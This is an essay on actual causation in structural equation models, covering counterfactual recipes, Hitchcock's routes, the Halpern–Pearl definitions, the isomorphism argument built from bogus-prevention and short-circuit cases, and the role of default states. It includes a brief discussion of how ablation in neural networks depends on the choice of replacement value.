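# Do Causal Claims Need Default States? The Isomorphism Argument, Its Critics, and What It Means for Ablation

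## Structural equations and the search for actual causes

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one in fact caused the other. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, whereas "Suzy's throw broke this window" is a claim of actual causation, the kind a court may have to settle before assigning responsibility. Philosophers have tried to define the relation at least since David Hume, and since about 2000 many have used structural equation models, or causal models, which go back to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. These models consist of variables and equations that describe how the variables depend on one another. The equations alone do not determine what caused what, so a theory also needs a rule for deriving claims of actual causation from a model, which McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* calls a "recipe".

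Ned Hall, Joseph Halpern and others have concluded that structural equations and the values of their variables are not enough to identify actual causes. They hold that a theory of causation must also specify which states are defaults, roughly the states things are in when nothing happens to them. In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) oppose adding defaults and favor a better choice of variables instead. Researchers who study neural networks by overwriting parts of them face a version of the same question, since they have to decide what to write in.

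### Variables, equations and interventions

Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, are throwing rocks at a window. They let go at the same moment, both rocks fly equally fast and arrive together, and the window shatters. McDonald models the story with three variables:

- X = 1 if Suzy throws, 0 if she does not
- Y = 1 if Billy throws, 0 if he does not
- Z = 1 if the window shatters, 0 if it does not

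The model has one equation, Z = max(X, Y), which sets Z to the larger of X and Y. Z is therefore 1 if at least one child throws and 0 if neither does. The actual values are X = 1 and Y = 1, so Z = 1. X and Y are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model, while Z is endogenous because an equation in the model determines its value.

In a structural equation, the left side depends on the right side but not the reverse, so the equals sign works like assignment in computer code rather than equality in algebra. The equation also covers cases that did not happen. For instance, it implies that if Billy had thrown and Suzy had not, the window would still have shattered. A model is accurate when its values match what happened and all the counterfactuals that follow from it are true.

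We work out those counterfactuals by intervening on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, on which the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame without using the gas or the igniter. This changes how well the meat cooks but not the gas level, because an intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets.

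### Where "without the cause, no effect" fails

An obvious first test, drawn from a remark of Hume's, is that one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. This works if Suzy throws her rock and Billy keeps hold of his, because setting X to 0 means the window does not break.

The recipe breaks down when both children throw. If X is set to 0, Z is max(0, 1), which is still 1, and setting Y to 0 instead gives the same result. By this recipe, neither throw is a cause, and the model contains nothing else that could be one. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and they disagree somewhat about how bad the result is. David Lewis, who gave the counterfactual approach its modern form, thought that people have no firm common-sense view of such cases and that the best overall theory should decide them. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic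 Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, side with the larger group who find it plain that each throw is a cause. McDonald agrees with that verdict but concedes that intuitions are less vivid here than elsewhere.

Nobody needs to hedge about early preemption. Both children throw, but this time Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course in mid-air, and only hers reaches the window. Add two variables, S for whether Suzy's rock hits the window and B for whether Billy's does:

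- S = X
- B = min(Y, 1 − X), so Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy does not
- Z = max(S, B)

The actual values are X = 1, Y = 1, S = 1, B = 0 and Z = 1. Suzy's throw clearly broke the window, and Billy's did not. But if we set X to 0, S becomes 0, B becomes 1, and the window still shatters. The simple recipe therefore fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause.

Lewis's repair was to look for chains of dependence and count the first event in any such chain as a cause of the last. The shattering depends on Suzy's rock hitting (if S is set to 0 while Suzy still throws, B stays at 0 and the window survives), and the hit depends on her throw, so her throw is a cause of the shattering. This handles early preemption but fails on late preemption, where nothing deflects Billy's rock. Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's flies through empty air a moment later. The only change to the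 model is that B = min(Y, 1 − S). If S is set to 0, B becomes 1 and the window still breaks, so the shattering no longer depends on Suzy's hit, which was the second link in the chain.

Treating every chain of counterfactual dependence as causation also counts too many events as causes. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) uses an example from Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but it hardly follows that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

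### Hitchcock's routes

Hitchcock proposes testing one path of influence at a time. A route from one variable to another is a sequence in which each variable appears on the right-hand side of the next one's equation. To test a route, he fixes at their actual values all variables that lie on other routes between the same endpoints but not on this one. He then changes the first variable. If the last one changes too, the route is active. One event caused another if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

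In early preemption, there are two routes from Suzy's throw (X) to the window shattering (Z), one through S and one through B. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set X to 0, then S and Z are also 0. The route through S is therefore active, and Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw (Y) has only the route through B. If we set Y to 0, the window still shatters because Suzy's rock hits it, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

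For the original rock throwers, though, this test, like the simple recipe, implies that neither throw is a cause. The only route from X to Z is direct, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and changing X makes no difference to Z while Y is 1. Hitchcock therefore offers a weaker test, which he admits is less intuitive and less well motivated. Under this test, we can change the values of variables off the route, as long as every variable on the route after the first keeps its actual value. If the last variable then depends on the first, the route is weakly active.

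In Suzy's case, setting Y to 0 is permissible because Z remains 1 while X is 1. If X is then set to 0 as well, Z drops to 0. The route is therefore weakly active and Suzy's throw is a cause, as is Billy's by the same reasoning. The proviso keeps the weaker test from finding too many causes in early preemption. Billy's throw would matter there only if Suzy's were removed, but removing hers would change B from 0 to 1, and B lies on Billy's route, so the proviso rules this out.

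### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008) define actual causes without mentioning routes. (The literature dates this version to 2005, when it first appeared in a journal.) The candidate cause is one or more variables X with actual values x, and the effect is any statement φ about the values of variables. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

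- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
- AC2. We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, P and W, with X in P, and find a setting x′ for X and a setting w′ for W such that:
  - (a) if X takes the values x′ and W takes the values w′, φ is false;
  - (b) if X keeps its actual values x, φ remains true whenever we give any subset of W its values from w′ and, at the same time, return any subset of P to its actual values.
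- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

(Halpern and Pearl use Z instead of P, but here Z already stands for the window.) P contains the variables in the process that runs from cause to effect, and W contains the surrounding variables. The witness is the setting that reveals the dependence in AC2(a). According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern describes AC2(a) as a necessity condition and AC2(b) as a sufficiency condition. AC3 excludes irrelevant extras, so if lighting a match is enough to cause a fire, lighting a match and sneezing does not count as the cause.

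Only endogenous variables can be causes on this definition, so X and Y in the rock-throwing example need equations of their own. Halpern and Pearl give such equations for two arsonists, each of whose matches is enough to burn down a forest. The forest fire has the same equation as the broken window. A background variable fixes what each arsonist intends, and whether each drops a match follows from that intention. We can model Suzy and Billy the same way and test whether Suzy's throw is a cause. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the window broke. For AC2, we put X and Z in P and Y in W, and let the witness be X = 0, Y = 0. AC2(a) holds because the window then survives. AC2(b) holds because, when we return X to 1, Z is 1 whether Y is 0 or 1 and whichever members of P we restore. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single variable. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning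 so is Billy's.

Preemption shows why AC2(b) has to hold for "any subset" of P. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we put Suzy's throw, X, in W and consider the witness in which neither child throws. The window survives, so AC2(a) holds. If Billy throws and Suzy still does not, his rock hits and the window breaks, as AC2(b) requires. The window also breaks if we restore every variable in P to its actual value, because that includes Suzy's rock hitting. But if we restore only B, Billy's rock misses, Suzy has not thrown, and the window stays intact. The witness therefore fails AC2(b), and no other witness satisfies both conditions. If we checked only the two extremes, restoring nothing and restoring everything, we would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause.

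The table below gives all the answers for the three stories. The last row gives the answers for Halpern's 2015 revision, which allows variables to be held only at their actual values.

| Recipe | Overdetermination | Early preemption | Late preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | neither throw | neither | neither |
| Lewis's chains | neither throw | Suzy's | neither |
| Active route | neither throw | Suzy's | Suzy's |
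| Weakly active route | each throw | Suzy's | Suzy's |
| AC1 to AC3 (2005) | each throw | Suzy's | Suzy's |
| 2015 revision | the two throws jointly | Suzy's | Suzy's |

Under the 2015 revision, a single throw is only part of a cause, though Halpern suggests that people ordinarily mean parts of causes when they speak of causes.

Every answer in the table depends on the choice of variables, and adding one can change the answer. If the hiker model includes only the boulder's fall, the duck and the survival, Hitchcock's test finds no active route from fall to survival, which is the sensible result. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable at its actual value and remove the fall, the hiker sees nothing, does not duck, and dies, so the fall becomes a cause of survival after all. Hitchcock responds by restricting which models are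 appropriate. Their equations must imply no false counterfactuals, they must not treat aspects of a single event as cause and effect, and they must leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously, such as a boulder in mid-air that never fell. Andreas and Günther object that handling preemption requires something just as odd, since we have to imagine that Suzy never threw and that Billy's rock missed anyway. Their complaint seems fair, because the third restriction rests on a judgment about what to take seriously that the equations do not supply.

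Halpern and Pearl accept the dependence on a model and call it "a feature of our model, not a bug", because arguments about causes are so often arguments about how to represent a situation. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* notes that the first part also considers a slightly more general definition, in which every setting used in AC2 must come from a set of allowable settings.

### What the numbers leave out

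The values 0 and 1 in these models are labels for alternatives, so 0 need not mean that nothing happened. Any consistent relabelling describes the same situation. Suppose we swap the labels on all three of the original variables, so that X′ = 0 means Suzy throws, Y′ = 0 means Billy throws and Z′ = 0 means the window shatters. The equation Z = max(X, Y) becomes Z′ = min(X′, Y′), and every actual value is 0. Someone who saw only the new version and read 0 as "nothing happened" might conclude that nobody threw and the window is intact, although Suzy and Billy both threw and the window shattered.

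Relabelling does not change the recipes' answers, because they depend only on whether a variable has its actual value or some other value, and whether the effect changes. Philosophers previously used neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and a shaded circle is a neuron that fires. Firing and not firing are not treated alike in these diagrams, as Andreas and Günther point out, so the diagrams include the idea of a resting state. Structural equations leave that idea out, so two stories can share all their equations and values even though one has an inactive state where the other has an action. People may then judge the causes in the two stories differently.

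### Ablation

Ablation in a neural network is an intervention in the sense above. A trained network is a computation in which each component, such as a single artificial neuron or a whole layer, turns numbers from earlier components into numbers for later ones. To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network on some input, replaces the component's activity with another value, runs the rest of the computation with that value, and measures how much the output changes, for example how much less probability the network assigns to the correct next word. A large change is evidence that the component contributed to the original output. But a single ablation is an instance of the simple dependence test, so it can miss a component if another would compensate for its loss, just as that test missed Suzy's throw. The researcher also has to choose a replacement value, such as zero, an average or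 the value from some other input, because the later components need a number to compute with. The size of the measured effect can depend on that choice.

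## Same equations, different causes: the isomorphism argument

An assassin means to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind. The king's bodyguard has already added an antidote, which would have neutralised any poison. The king drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused his survival, since the coffee was harmless anyway. Philosophers call this case bogus prevention.

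We can model it with the rock throwers' three variables by giving them new meanings:

- X = 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, 0 if she puts it in
- Y = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, 0 if he does not
- Z = 1 if the king survives, 0 if he dies

The king dies only if the coffee contains poison and no antidote, so Z = max(X, Y). The same equation describes Suzy, Billy and the window. The table compares the two stories.

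| X | Y | Z | Rock throwers | King's coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both throw, window shatters | no poison, antidote, king survives |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | only Suzy throws, window shatters | no poison, no antidote, king survives |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | only Billy throws, window shatters | poison, antidote, king survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither throws, window intact | poison, no antidote, king dies |

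As McDonald points out, the model is accurate for both stories, since in each the top row describes what happened and the other rows are true counterfactuals. Y = 1 stands for Billy's throw in one story and the antidote in the other. A rule that uses only the equation and the actual values must treat the two the same way, yet people tend to say that Billy's throw is a cause and the antidote isn't.

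The recipes' answers do not depend on letting X = 1 stand for something the assassin did not do. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) uses the more natural coding, in which 1 stands for poisoning, for giving the antidote and for dying. The victim then dies if there is poison and no antidote, and the answers stay the same because the two codings differ only in their labels.

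Hitchcock credits the case to Eric Hiddleston, whose *Causal powers* (2005) criticized both Hitchcock's routes account and the Halpern–Pearl definition. Both accounts count each rock throw as a cause because the outcome would depend on it if the other child had not thrown. The corresponding possibility in the king's case is that the assassin did add the poison. The king's survival would then depend on the antidote, so both accounts imply that the antidote caused it.

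### A second pair, built on preemption

Early preemption is a stronger basis for an argument than the rock throwers, because judgments about overdetermination are weak. It also has an isomorphic partner. In Hitchcock's version, an assassin poisons the victim's coffee, and a backup would have poisoned it if she had not. Let A = 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B = 1 if the backup does, and D = 1 if the victim dies.

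- B = 1 − A
- D = max(A, B)

The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. The assassin's poisoning caused the death, even though the victim would have died without it.

Now suppose an assistant bodyguard wants a promotion and decides to stage a rescue. He puts an antidote in the coffee. A friend then adds poison, which the friend would not have done without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let A = 1 if the assistant adds the antidote, P = 1 if the friend adds the poison, and S = 1 if the victim survives.

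- P = A
- S = max(A, 1 − P)

If we replace P with N = 1 − P, so that N = 1 means there is no poison, the equations become N = 1 − A and S = max(A, N). The actual values are A = 1, N = 0 and S = 1. These are the equations and values of the backup story, with N in place of B, S in place of D, and the antidote in place of the assassin's poisoning.

Many people nevertheless deny that the antidote saved the victim. The antidote neutralised a real dose of poison, but the poison was there only because of the antidote. Hitchcock named the case "Counterexample to Hitchcock" because his route test wrongly counts the antidote as a cause of survival. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the direct route from antidote to survival is active.

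### The same match in neurons

Poisoning cases involve motives, duties and blame, any of which might influence people's judgments. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, uses neuron diagrams, which involve none of these. He calls cases like the staged rescue "short circuits". We can build two seven-neuron networks on his pattern, one with a backup and one with a short circuit. In both, a neuron has the value 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not, and we ask whether C's firing caused E to fire.

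| Neuron | Backup network | Value | Short-circuit network | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | exogenous | 1 | exogenous | 1 |
| C | exogenous | 1 | exogenous | 1 |
| D | exogenous | 1 | exogenous | 0 |
| B | C | 1 | C | 1 |
| F | min(D, 1 − C) | 0 | max(D, C) | 1 |
| G | max(B, F) | 1 | min(F, 1 − B) | 0 |
| E | min(A, G) | 1 | min(A, 1 − G) | 1 |

In the backup network, E fires only if it receives signals from both A and G. C makes B fire, and B makes G fire. D would have made G fire through F, but C inhibits F. This is early preemption, and C's firing is a cause of E's firing.

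In the short-circuit network, A makes E fire unless G inhibits E. C makes F fire, and F would make G fire, which would stop E. But C also makes B fire, and B keeps G silent. C therefore creates a threat to E and removes it. If C had never fired, F and G would have stayed silent and A would have made E fire anyway. It seems wrong to say that C caused E to fire.

To show that the networks are isomorphic, take the short-circuit network and define D′ = 1 − D, F′ = 1 − F and G′ = 1 − G. A, B, C and E keep their labels. Then substitute:

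- F′ = 1 − max(1 − D′, C) = min(D′, 1 − C)
- G′ = 1 − min(1 − F′, 1 − B) = max(B, F′)
- E = min(A, 1 − (1 − G′)) = min(A, G′)

B = C needs no change, and the resulting equations are those of the backup network. The actual values match too, since D = 0, F = 1 and G = 0 become D′ = 1, F′ = 0 and G′ = 1. C has the same label, value and place in the equations in both networks, but it seems to be a cause of E's firing in only one of them.

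### The argument, premise by premise

Halpern and Hitchcock call this "the problem of isomorphism" in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). The argument runs as follows for the rock throwers and the king.

1. The model Z = max(X, Y), with every variable at 1, is accurate of both stories under their respective interpretations.
2. The two interpreted models are isomorphic, and Billy's throw in one corresponds to the antidote in the other.
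3. A recipe uses only a model's equations and actual values, so it gives corresponding events the same causal status.
4. Billy's throw was a cause of the shattering, but the antidote was not a cause of the king's survival.
5. Therefore, equations and actual values do not settle what caused what.

The argument for the preemption pair has the same form, with premise 4 about the assassin's poisoning and the assistant's antidote. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

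Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, because anyone can check them by working through the possible values. The stories stipulate that the antidote doesn't fail and the rocks don't miss, so it is no objection that real ones sometimes do. It is more promising to dispute premise 3, premise 4 or the unstated assumption that an accurate model is good enough to use.

### Would a better recipe help?

Halpern and Pearl had repaired their definition before. In an example by Pearl and Mark Hopkins, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots him, or if C loads a gun and shoots him. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads his own gun and shoots the prisoner. Under the original 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version blocks this by requiring that the prisoner still die if we make only some of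 those changes. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

One might hope for a similar repair here. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, keeps AC1 and AC3 from the earlier definition but replaces both parts of AC2 with a single condition:

- There is a set W of endogenous variables and a setting x′ for the candidate cause X such that, if X takes the values x′ while every variable in W keeps its actual value, φ is false.

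Halpern no longer needs AC2(b), which restricted the use of non-actual settings. His motivation is that we point to what actually happened when we argue that Suzy's rock broke the window and Billy's did not.

The new definition does rule out the antidote by itself as a cause of the king's survival. Without the antidote, the king still survives because there is no poison, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that. But the definition also rules out Billy's throw by itself as a cause of the shattering, because Suzy's rock would still break the window. In each case, we have to change both candidates to change the outcome. The cause of the shattering is therefore "Suzy throws and Billy throws", and the cause of the king's survival is "no poison and antidote". AC3 holds in both cases because changing only one part would not change the outcome.

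Halpern says the joint cause in the king's case "does not seem so unreasonable", since the king would have died if both halves had been different, though he allows that intuitions may differ. But the antidote and Billy's throw are each only part of a joint cause, so both are causes if parts of causes count as causes, and neither is otherwise. Halpern thinks people ordinarily do count parts. He also proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, so counting parts brings back the original problem of the antidote counting as a cause.

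The 2015 definition also fails on the staged rescue. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause by itself. The short-circuit network gives the same result. With F held at 1, silencing C also silences B, which lets G fire and stops E. Halpern agrees that no version of the definition handles cases like this on its own, so he adds a normality ranking, which excludes witnesses that are too abnormal.

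The same argument applies to any recipe whose only inputs are equations and actual values, not just to Halpern's definition. Such a recipe cannot distinguish isomorphic models unless it treats the numerals themselves as special, for example by counting only variables with the value 1 as possible causes. But then swapping labels would change what caused what, unless a rule fixed which state must be labeled 0. That rule would be extra information about the situation, expressed through the labels, so premise 3 still holds.

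### Could the verdicts be wrong?

Premise 4 rests on intuition, which Hitchcock relies on cautiously. He suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind people's causal judgments, only various conflicting factors, and he declines to say which verdicts are correct. He wants a theory to explain why people are more strongly inclined to deny causation in bogus prevention than in overdetermination. This weaker claim is easier to defend than premise 4, but it also supports less, because a difference in how strongly people are inclined to say something could come from psychology or habits of speech rather than from causation.

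Someone who holds that equations and values alone determine what causes what could deny premise 4 in two ways. They could accept that the antidote caused the king to survive, but that seems hard to accept, since the king was never in danger. Or they could deny that either throw, taken alone, caused the window to shatter. This is easier to accept, since Lewis was willing to let the best overall theory decide such cases.

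The choice is different for the preemption pair. Hardly anyone will deny that the assassin's poisoning caused the death in the backup story, so the defender has to say that the antidote saved the victim in the staged rescue. The intuition that it didn't is weaker here. Hitchcock reports that some people think the antidote was a cause and that many have no clear view, and he doesn't consider the case a decisive objection even to his own earlier theory.

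These two denials are consistent with each other. An antidote saves someone who drinks poison but not someone who drinks harmless coffee, and when two rocks break a window together, neither throw is the cause by itself. The 2015 definition yields exactly these verdicts if parts of causes do not count as causes. This seems the best position for anyone who wants to reject premise 4, because it gives up only the less secure intuition in each pair. It still requires us to say that a staged rescue was a real one, and that C made E fire in the short-circuit network. Halpern calls the verdict on the staged rescue unreasonable and relies on normality to avoid it.

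Another possible reply is that preventions are not genuine causes, or are causes only in a secondary sense, as some philosophers hold. On that view, the antidote is not a cause because keeping a man alive is preventing his death. But as Hitchcock notes, it would be just as odd to say that the bodyguard prevented the king's death, so we would still need to explain why this is not even a prevention. The reply also needs a way to tell preventions from other causes, and the equation Z = max(X, Y) does not provide one.

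Halpern and Hitchcock raise a different worry about intuitions. A homeowner goes on vacation, the weather is hot and dry, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them, so their death depends on both factors in the same way. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore have argued that the weather was a cause and the neighbour's failure was not. Other writers disagree, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that any theory could fit all the published opinions without contradicting itself. They call this "the problem of disagreement" and respond by letting people use different normality rankings for the same equations. If they are right, premise 4 may be true only relative to a ranking. The conclusion would then be that equations and values don't determine what caused what, partly because there is no single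 answer.

### Is an accurate model enough?

The argument also assumes that we may apply a recipe to any accurate model. According to McDonald, either the intuition that the cases differ is mistaken, or the shared model, though accurate, is not apt for at least one of them. McDonald reports that writers have uniformly chosen to blame the model, and that they disagree about what a model needs besides accuracy. Most say it needs a distinction between default and deviant states, but Blanchard and Schaffer say it needs more variables, such as one for whether the antidote neutralises any poison.

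This kind of reply is available because premises 1 to 4 do not establish the broad conclusion in step 5. They show that the equations and values of these particular models do not settle what caused what, but they leave open whether those of some other accurate model would. Establishing the broad conclusion would require a pair of stories whose models remain isomorphic however much detail we add to both, but which we still judge differently. Neither the king's coffee nor the staged rescue is guaranteed to meet this requirement.

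### Why the missing piece need not be a default

Hall argues that the simple models leave something out because standard structural equations don't distinguish an object's default state from departures from that state. The seven-neuron pair makes this diagnosis appealing, because the substitution that turns one network into the other swaps firing and not firing for D, F and G, and not firing is a neuron's resting state. If we mark each neuron's resting value in both models, they are no longer isomorphic.

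But many other notes would have the same effect. The networks also differ in which connections excite and which inhibit. In the backup network, a chain of firing neurons runs from C through B and G to E. In the short-circuit network, G never fires, and B affects E only by keeping G silent. Someone who thinks that causes must be linked to their effects by an unbroken chain of signals could explain the judgments about C without mentioning defaults, though they would still have to say what counts as a signal. Hiddleston instead argued that preemption, overdetermination and related puzzles are best explained by a theory of causal powers, with separate accounts of powers to generate an effect and powers to prevent one. The terms "generate" and "prevent" may already assume that the effect is normally absent, but showing this would take a further argument.

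Defaults seem to play no part in another isomorphic pair. Halpern discusses an example from Brad Weslake in which a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on, and A's position seems to have nothing to do with it. A second lamp is on if at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when at least two switches share a position, so the two lamps have the same equation. But Halpern thinks it reasonable to call A's position a cause of the second lamp being on. The only empty position is 0, and it is empty partly because A is at 1.

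Adding variables for the mechanism is enough to distinguish the two lamps. For the second lamp, we add a variable for whether each position is empty. If we move A to 0 while holding fixed that position 1 is not empty, no position counts as empty and the lamp goes off, so A's position is a cause under the 2015 definition. For the first lamp, we add a variable for whether each position holds at least two switches. Position −1 holds at least two wherever A is, so A's position is not a cause. Neither story gives the switches a resting or normal position, and this solution does not need one.

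Hitchcock also discusses, in a reply to an anonymous referee, a case where defaults alone did not give him a verdict he was happy with. Suppose the victim's coffee really is poisoned, and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise it. If X and Y stand for the two doses of antidote and Z for survival, this is a third story with the equation Z = max(X, Y) and every variable at 1. Hitchcock's default-based account implies that neither bodyguard caused the victim to survive. He admits that this may seem counterintuitive, though he thinks people are less inclined to see causation here than when two poisoners kill someone. He then points out that whichever antidote goes in first neutralises the poison. If we add variables for the state of the coffee after each bodyguard acts, the case looks like late preemption, and his account gives the better verdict that only the first bodyguard caused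 the survival.

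## What a default is and how it enters the theory

Coffee with no antidote in it could count as the default because it stays that way if nobody adds anything, or because most coffee is like that. But if the king's bodyguard has orders to add an antidote every morning, leaving it out would surprise people. Philosophers have used the word "default" for all of these ideas. Anyone who relies on defaults in a theory has to say which kind they mean and how defaults help determine what caused what.

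### What people mean by "default"

Hall uses "default" to mean the state a thing is in when nothing acts on it. A particle in Newtonian physics keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it, and a neuron in a neuron diagram stays dormant unless another neuron stimulates it. Similarly, Hitchcock takes a variable's default value to be the one we would expect if we had no information about causes that might have intervened, and he counts any other value as deviant. He relies on scientific or folk theory to determine which states persist by themselves.

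This sort of default depends on how we describe a system and on its history. In everyday thinking, living people stay alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. A physiologist, who knows how much work a body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. In the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Defaults can also be processes rather than absences. Hitchcock counts normal digestion as a default, even though digestion carries the poison into a poisoned man's blood.

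Other writers mean what usually happens, what people ought to do, or how a thing is supposed to work. These can all come apart.

| Sense | The default is | A case where it differs from another sense |
|---|---|---|
| Inert state | what a thing does when nothing acts on it | an engine left alone stays off, though its function is to run |
| Typical | what usually happens | most drivers on a road may break the speed limit |
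| Expected by a norm | what morality, law or a policy requires | a bodyguard's orders may call for an antidote in every cup |
| Proper function | how an organ or machine is supposed to work | in an epidemic, most lungs may work badly |

*Graded Causation and Defaults* allows for all of these senses and another from logic, in which a default is an assumption we make until we learn more. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Halpern and Hitchcock think people often substitute one sense for another, because they tend to reason from how someone ought to behave rather than from statistics. They concede that this can go wrong, as when schools treated the majority's habit as a rule and forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

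Norms seem to affect causal judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none when she needs to write down a message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. In the story, both groups typically take pens, so the difference is hard to attribute to frequency.

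Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done exactly the same thing. These results show that norms influence what people say about causes. Whether norms should influence causal claims depends partly on how objective we think causation is.

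### When no state is inert

Hall admits that his test for a default is itself causal. To find a neuron's resting state, we ask what it does when nothing acts on it, and acting on something is a way of causing something. This matters more for explaining causation in wholly non-causal terms than for finding the causes of a particular event, since we can know that neurons stay dormant unless stimulated without knowing whether C made E fire. Hitchcock defends his use of counterfactuals in the same way, arguing that even if they turn out to be causal, they involve a different causal notion from the one he wants to analyse.

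Some systems may have no default in Hall's sense. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell has one of four colours, none of which is inert. If we suppose that a neuron had not fired, the only alternative is that it was dormant, but if we suppose that a red cell had not been red, there are three alternatives and we have to consider each of them.

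Suppose a red or green cell turns its neighbour blue at the next step, while a blue or yellow cell turns it yellow. When a red cell turns its neighbour blue, is its being red a cause? If the cell had been green, the neighbour would still have turned blue, but if it had been yellow, the neighbour would have turned yellow. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the cell's being red as a cause, because it requires only one alternative that would have changed the outcome. We might prefer to include the comparison in the claim and say that the neighbour turned blue because the cell was red rather than yellow. Either way, the cells affect one another, so a theory that requires inert states would leave out some causation.

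More familiar systems raise the same difficulty. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow (2022) describes a switch that sends current to a lamp through either a left or a right wire. The lamp lights up in both positions. The equations match those of a preemption story, but setting the switch to the left does not seem to cause the lamp to light. Gallow distinguishes the switch from an assassin on the grounds that neither switch position is more of a default than the other, while the assassin's doing nothing is more of a default than her poisoning someone.

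Gallow's rough test for a default state is whether it feels natural to describe it by saying that nothing happened. A second clue is what we imagine when we suppose that an event didn't happen. If we suppose that a chef didn't poison the president's dinner, we imagine an unpoisoned dinner, not a chef with a revolver. If we suppose that he didn't cook a normal dinner, we imagine him standing around. So a variable can have three values ordered from most to least default: standing around, cooking a normal dinner, and cooking a poisoned one.

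### Hall's reductions

Hall's positive account, in section 7 of *Structural Equations and Causation*, uses defaults to simplify the situation before testing for dependence. An event C caused an event E if either of these holds:

- E would not have occurred without C.
- There is a reduction of the actual situation in which C and E still occur and E would not have occurred without C.

A reduction is a situation that obeys the same equations and in which every variable has either its actual or its default value. We get one by changing exogenous variables and using the equations to calculate the rest.

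For the rock throwers, not throwing is the default, so one reduction has Suzy throwing and Billy doing nothing. In that reduction, the window shatters because of Suzy's rock alone, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, Billy's throw is also a cause. In the king's case, the coffee actually contains no poison, which is also the default. No reduction can therefore include poison, so the king's survival never depends on the antidote.

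Hall gets the verdicts he wants for the seven-neuron networks. In the backup network, we can set D to 0 without changing any other neuron. If C then doesn't fire, neither do B, G or E, so C is a cause. In the short-circuit network, D is already at its default, and we have to keep A and C firing for E and C to occur. The only reduction left is the actual situation, in which E would have fired without C, so C is not a cause.

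Hall's account also handles late preemption. If we remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits the window. That hit is neither actual nor a default, so the resulting situation is not a reduction and Billy's throw is not a cause. But the account still depends on the choice of variables. In the three-variable version of the backup poisoner story, the assassin's action is the only exogenous variable, so no reduction removes the backup, and the assassin's poisoning does not count as a cause. Adding a variable for whether the backup is ready solves this.

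### Hitchcock's self-contained networks

Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when we can trust the simple dependence test. He starts from the principle that a variable should have its default value if all the variables that directly affect it have theirs. He calls this the Principle of Sufficient Reason, after Leibniz. A causal model can violate this principle. In the backup story, the backup poisons the coffee if the assassin does nothing, so a default leads to a deviant action.

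Hitchcock tests whether X caused Y using the network of X, Y and every variable on a path between them. The network is self-contained if each variable with inputs in the network takes a default value whenever those inputs do and its inputs from outside the network keep their actual values. In a self-contained network, X caused Y if and only if Y depends counterfactually on X.

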